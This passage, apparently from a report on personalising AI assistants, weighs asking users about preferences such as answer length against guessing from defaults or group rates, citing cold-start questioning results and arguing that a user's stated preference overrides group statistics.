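Which question the system asks matters too. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, cite research in which 29% of language models' attempts to find out what a user wanted led to responses that matched the user's preferences worse than a generic answer did. Their method, CAPE, first learns from complete profiles which preferences tend to go together. For example, people who want detailed explanations often want worked examples too. It then picks the questions whose answers best predict the user's other preferences.

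After five questions, the answers matched 80.8% of users' preferences, compared with 68.5% for a system that had learned to ask by trial and error. But language models simulated the users. In PRISM-X, a GPT-4o simulation that read a person's conversations picked that person's favourite of the four models only 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Real people may also have less orderly preferences and be less willing to answer five questions.

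### Asking, guessing and the default in the running example

Let a wrong answer length cost a user 1 and a question cost *c*. Suppose the user replies accurately and the reply settles the length of the next *m* answers. Asking is then better than guessing if

*c* < *m* × (the share of users for whom the guess is wrong)

A single default is wrong for 50% of users. Under the true rates assumed earlier, giving short answers to group A and long ones to group B is wrong for 41%, in line with the accuracy formula. For a single answer, asking is better than using the default if a question is less than 0.50 times as bad for the user as a wrong answer, and better than guessing from the group if it is less than 0.41 times as bad. Knowing the group changes whether to ask only if the value is between those two figures.

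Going by area is wrong for 40%, slightly better than going by group, and adding the user's group doesn't improve on it.

If the company has only the totals, the group guess could be wrong for anywhere from 20% to 60% of users. If asking a user is less than 0.20 times as bad as guessing wrong, asking is better whatever the true error rate, so the company doesn't need to estimate it. If asking is more than 0.50 times as bad, the default is better than asking. The choice between asking and the group guess depends on the error rate only between these figures, and the company can't work out that rate from the totals.

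Asking is much easier to justify when the assistant can use the reply for many later answers. Over ten answers, the group guess is wrong about four times, so asking is better unless one question bothers the user more than four wrong answers. If one reply in ten is misleading, that threshold falls to about three wrong answers. A question about preferred answer length is therefore easy to justify for someone who uses the assistant every day, but hard for someone who wants a single fact.

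### A procedure for choosing

A company should begin with the best single default, because it needs no personal data and produced most of the gain in PRISM-X. It should choose that default using a random sample of users and consider which mistake does more harm. In the running example, users are evenly split, so a company that thinks a missing warning is worse than a wasted minute should start with long answers.

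The company should then test any group rule against that default on individual users. It needs to test only the people whom the rule would treat differently. If the default is long answers, these are the members of group A, who would now get short ones. If 59% of them actually prefer short answers, the company would have to survey roughly 240 to have an 80% chance of confirming that most do. They should be real people whose data was not used to build the rule, since traits can seem useful merely because they help a model recognise people it has already seen. If the system will have to guess who belongs to group A, the test should use those guesses so that the results reflect its errors.

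An evaluation should report the errors for each group alongside the average. P-GenRM predicted 65% of choices overall, but between 58% and 75% depending on the cluster. The evaluation should also count the users who were better off before the change. In this example, moving group A from long answers to short ones helps 59% of its members and harms the other 41%, who may never learn why their answers changed.

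The next step is to compare the remaining error with the burden a question puts on the user. Group rates are useful here even if they are too weak to act on, because asking helps most when a group is evenly split. If 95% of a group wants long answers, asking will rarely be worth the interruption, but the other 5% need an easy way to object without waiting to be asked.

A user's stated preference should override the group rate, however high that rate is. A system that only maximised accuracy would sometimes follow the group rate instead. Suppose 95% of a group wants long answers, people state the wrong preference 10% of the time, and a member asks for short answers. Bayes' rule gives only a 32% chance that the member really wants short answers, so the system would ignore the request. If the member asks a second time, and the mistakes are independent, the chance rises to 81%. Following the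 first request does little harm, since the user can easily reverse it, whereas ignoring it would force people with unusual preferences to repeat their requests.
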